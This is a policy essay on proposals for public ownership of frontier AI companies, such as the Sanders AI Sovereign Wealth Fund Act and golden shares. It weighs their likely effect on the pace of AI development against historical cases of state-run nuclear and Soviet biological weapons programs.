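Senator Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026, three months before his bill to ban superintelligence. He said Americans "must have the ability to slow it down," according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. The threshold would be $200 million in annual AI receipts, and companies would have 90 days to hand over the shares, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion.

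*An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis by the free-market research group American Action Forum, explains how the transfer would work. A company with 100 shares would create 100 new ones and give them to the government, so the existing owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. Because the tax applies to every class of stock, founders could not keep control by holding shares with extra votes. The company would also have to give the fund one new share for every share it issued later.

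A seven-member commission, including one AI safety expert, would vote the shares and choose directors for each company. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress. The directors would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare and three other goals even when this reduced profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. This would remove the doubt in ordinary corporate law about whether directors may openly sacrifice profit.

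With half the board's votes, the commission could block proposals but could not pass its own. On a board of four public and four private directors, a motion fails if the vote splits 4–4. The public directors could therefore block a training run that needed the board's approval, but they could not by themselves stop one that managers had already started. The commission's power over the pace of work would depend on which decisions had to come to the board, and it would need at least one private director's vote to change that.

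The bill also forbids the commission from coordinating how the companies compete. Congress would have a good reason for this, since one shareholder with seats on every board could otherwise fix prices. But pausing all the companies at once would look much like coordination. If the commission could only slow them one at a time, each company it slowed would lose customers to the others, which would hurt the commission's own fund.

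The bill might slow AI more by making it harder to raise money than through the fund's votes. To raise another $100, a company worth $1,000 after the tax, with 100 shares in private hands and 100 in the fund, would have to sell about 22 new shares at $4.50 each and give the fund another 22 for free. The original private owners' shares would fall in value from $500 to $450, so half of the money raised would in effect go to the fund at their expense. The company would also have to give the fund matching shares when it paid employees in stock. Companies would therefore borrow more and sell less stock, which could slow frontier training because it depends on investors who buy stock.

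Large companies would also have to separate their AI work from everything else within 90 days. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (the text says $1,000 a year) reports that the two parts could not share staff or financing. Google DeepMind would so lose the income from Google's search advertising. But these effects would be hard to control and would affect both safe and dangerous work. According to Reason, the tax would even apply to Tesla and Dell.

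Once the fund existed, the public would have a stake in AI's growth. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value a year, or $350 billion at the start, a little over $1,000 per American if all of it went to direct payments. A pause that cut the companies' value by 40 percent would cut the payment to about $600. Norway is a discouraging example, because the state owns 67 percent of the oil company Equinor, a larger share than Sanders wants of any AI company, and has not used it to restrain the company. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed that Equinor stop exploring for oil and gas, and the state could have passed any of these proposals.

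If the bill passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

### Smaller stakes and soft nationalization

President Trump wanted a share of the companies too, but by agreement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June on a plan for OpenAI to donate stock to the government to finance a fund that would share AI profits with the public. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, so the government would gain by helping the company grow. A stake this small gives the government little control. When it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

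Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which kinds of ownership spread AI's profits and which strengthen public oversight. A "golden share", a single share that carries a veto over specified decisions, does almost nothing to spread profits but could do a lot to strengthen oversight. The Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel. A golden share in an AI company could carry a veto over training runs above a certain size, and the government would have to acquire almost no equity. But the administration used its rights in U.S. Steel to keep an Illinois plant running after the company had planned to idle it. A president with a veto over training runs might never use it, or might trade it for something else.

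The government can also get much of what it wants without owning shares. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI governance researchers, called this "soft nationalization" in 2024. It means a growing combination of controls, such as reporting rules, security clearances, limits on customers and government direction of computing power. The Cairo Review predicts three stages in the United States. The government first learns what the companies are doing, then requires permission for some training runs and releases, and finally brings the companies into classified military work. A full takeover would come only if these measures failed, or after a crisis.

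The stage at which companies need permission matters most for restraint, and it amounts to licensing. It would give the government more power over the pace of work than owning half the shares would, because an official could refuse a training run without anyone else's vote. The final stage could undo this restraint, because once military planning and cyber operations depended on frontier models, the armed forces would want the next model as much as the companies' investors do.

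### The American arsenal

State ownership of nuclear weapons did not make the United States build fewer of them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred private companies from owning them, yet the stockpile grew from nine warheads in 1946 to about 300 in 1950, more than 18,000 in 1960 and a peak of 31,255 in 1967.

In October 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed. President Truman went ahead in January 1950. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and the military and several members of Congress wanted a more powerful weapon. Four years later, the Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges against him.

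After that, the arsenal grew partly because each service wanted its share. The Air Force had bombers and missiles, the Navy put missiles in submarines, and the Army acquired nuclear artillery shells. Planners listed Soviet targets and asked for enough warheads to destroy them. The lists grew longer as the Commission's plants produced more warheads. These organizations made no profit from the bomb, but they gained budgets, promotions and a larger role in any future war.

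The American case is not a clean test of public ownership, because private companies built the bombers and missiles and lobbied to sell more of them. The United States also faced a rival, and a private nuclear weapons industry selling to the same government might have built weapons just as fast.

The history after the peak supports the other side of the argument. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H.W. Bush announced on television that he was withdrawing nearly all US short-range nuclear weapons, without waiting for a treaty or a vote in Congress. The US stockpile shrank by more than a quarter over the following year. As in South Africa, the leader wanted restraint once the threat had receded, and state ownership let him impose it quickly.

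### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet biological weapons program is a better test, since the Soviet Union had no private arms makers. It signed the treaty banning these weapons in 1972 and soon afterward began to greatly expand its program. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

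Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist, persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. His field had suffered for decades under official hostility to genetics, and a military program could get laboratories and foreign equipment that civilian science could not. Many Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were lying about having given up their own biological weapons. The program had no investors, but the scientists' ambition and the officials' mistrust were enough to drive it.

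Secrecy then protected the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. Even Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned against the American program, found the official story plausible in the 1980s, before leading the team that disproved it in the 1990s. President Boris Yeltsin's ban on the program, issued by decree in April 1992, was also quick, but outsiders have never been able to inspect the main military laboratories to confirm that they obeyed it.

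An American AI project would face more critics and a freer press than Biopreparat did. But its staff's careers would also depend on the next model, and its military customers would also suspect a foreign rival of cheating.

### Secrecy, power and scrutiny

American Action Forum, one of the strongest opponents of public ownership, warns that government directors would slow innovation, which is exactly what Sanders wants from it. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both outright ownership and public shareholdings because he thinks officials would end up choosing which companies to support and which technical methods to develop. He would address the risks through general regulations and broad taxes instead. The loss of speed alone won't persuade readers who think frontier AI is dangerous, but Thierer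 is probably right that the state would be bad at choosing what to slow. Officials with half the shares might delay a useful product over a dispute about jobs and approve a dangerous training run that the Pentagon had requested.

Supporters of a government project put more weight on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. If so, a pause might gain little, because China could steal the latest model and continue from there. Aschenbrenner thinks adequate protection would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. But state control does not guarantee secrecy. Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos under Army security. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* adds that governments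 have relied on privately produced steel, explosives and electricity without taking over those industries. The Pentagon already makes private contractors follow strict security rules, and it could ask the same of AI companies.

The disagreement about power is harder to settle. Aschenbrenner says that the chief executive of an AI company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and that only the state has laws, courts and traditions of obedience strong enough to control it. Barnett and Scher fear that officials in charge of a national project could use it to seize power. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives their view some support. Anthropic owned Claude, so it could refuse to let the military use the model for mass surveillance. The director of a state laboratory could have objected or resigned, but a successor would have carried out the order. Several private owners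 also check one another, though only weakly if they all race.

A state owner would face less outside scrutiny. Anthropic had to publish its computing commitments before it could sell shares, and no such rule applies to a classified project. Staff would also find it harder to warn the public. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal dissent channel in which a panel outside the employee's chain of command would review each complaint, but she notes that no one has tested whether whistleblower law protects federal employees who use such channels.

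The nuclear program shows that a public owner can conceal hazards from the public for decades. In December 1949 the Hanford plant deliberately released radioactive iodine over eastern Washington in an experiment, and residents did not learn of it until 1986. The Atomic Energy Commission both ran the weapons plants and set their safety rules. After years of complaints that the Commission was too favorable to the industry it supervised, Congress gave civilian reactors a separate regulator in 1974, but it left the weapons plants largely to regulate themselves.
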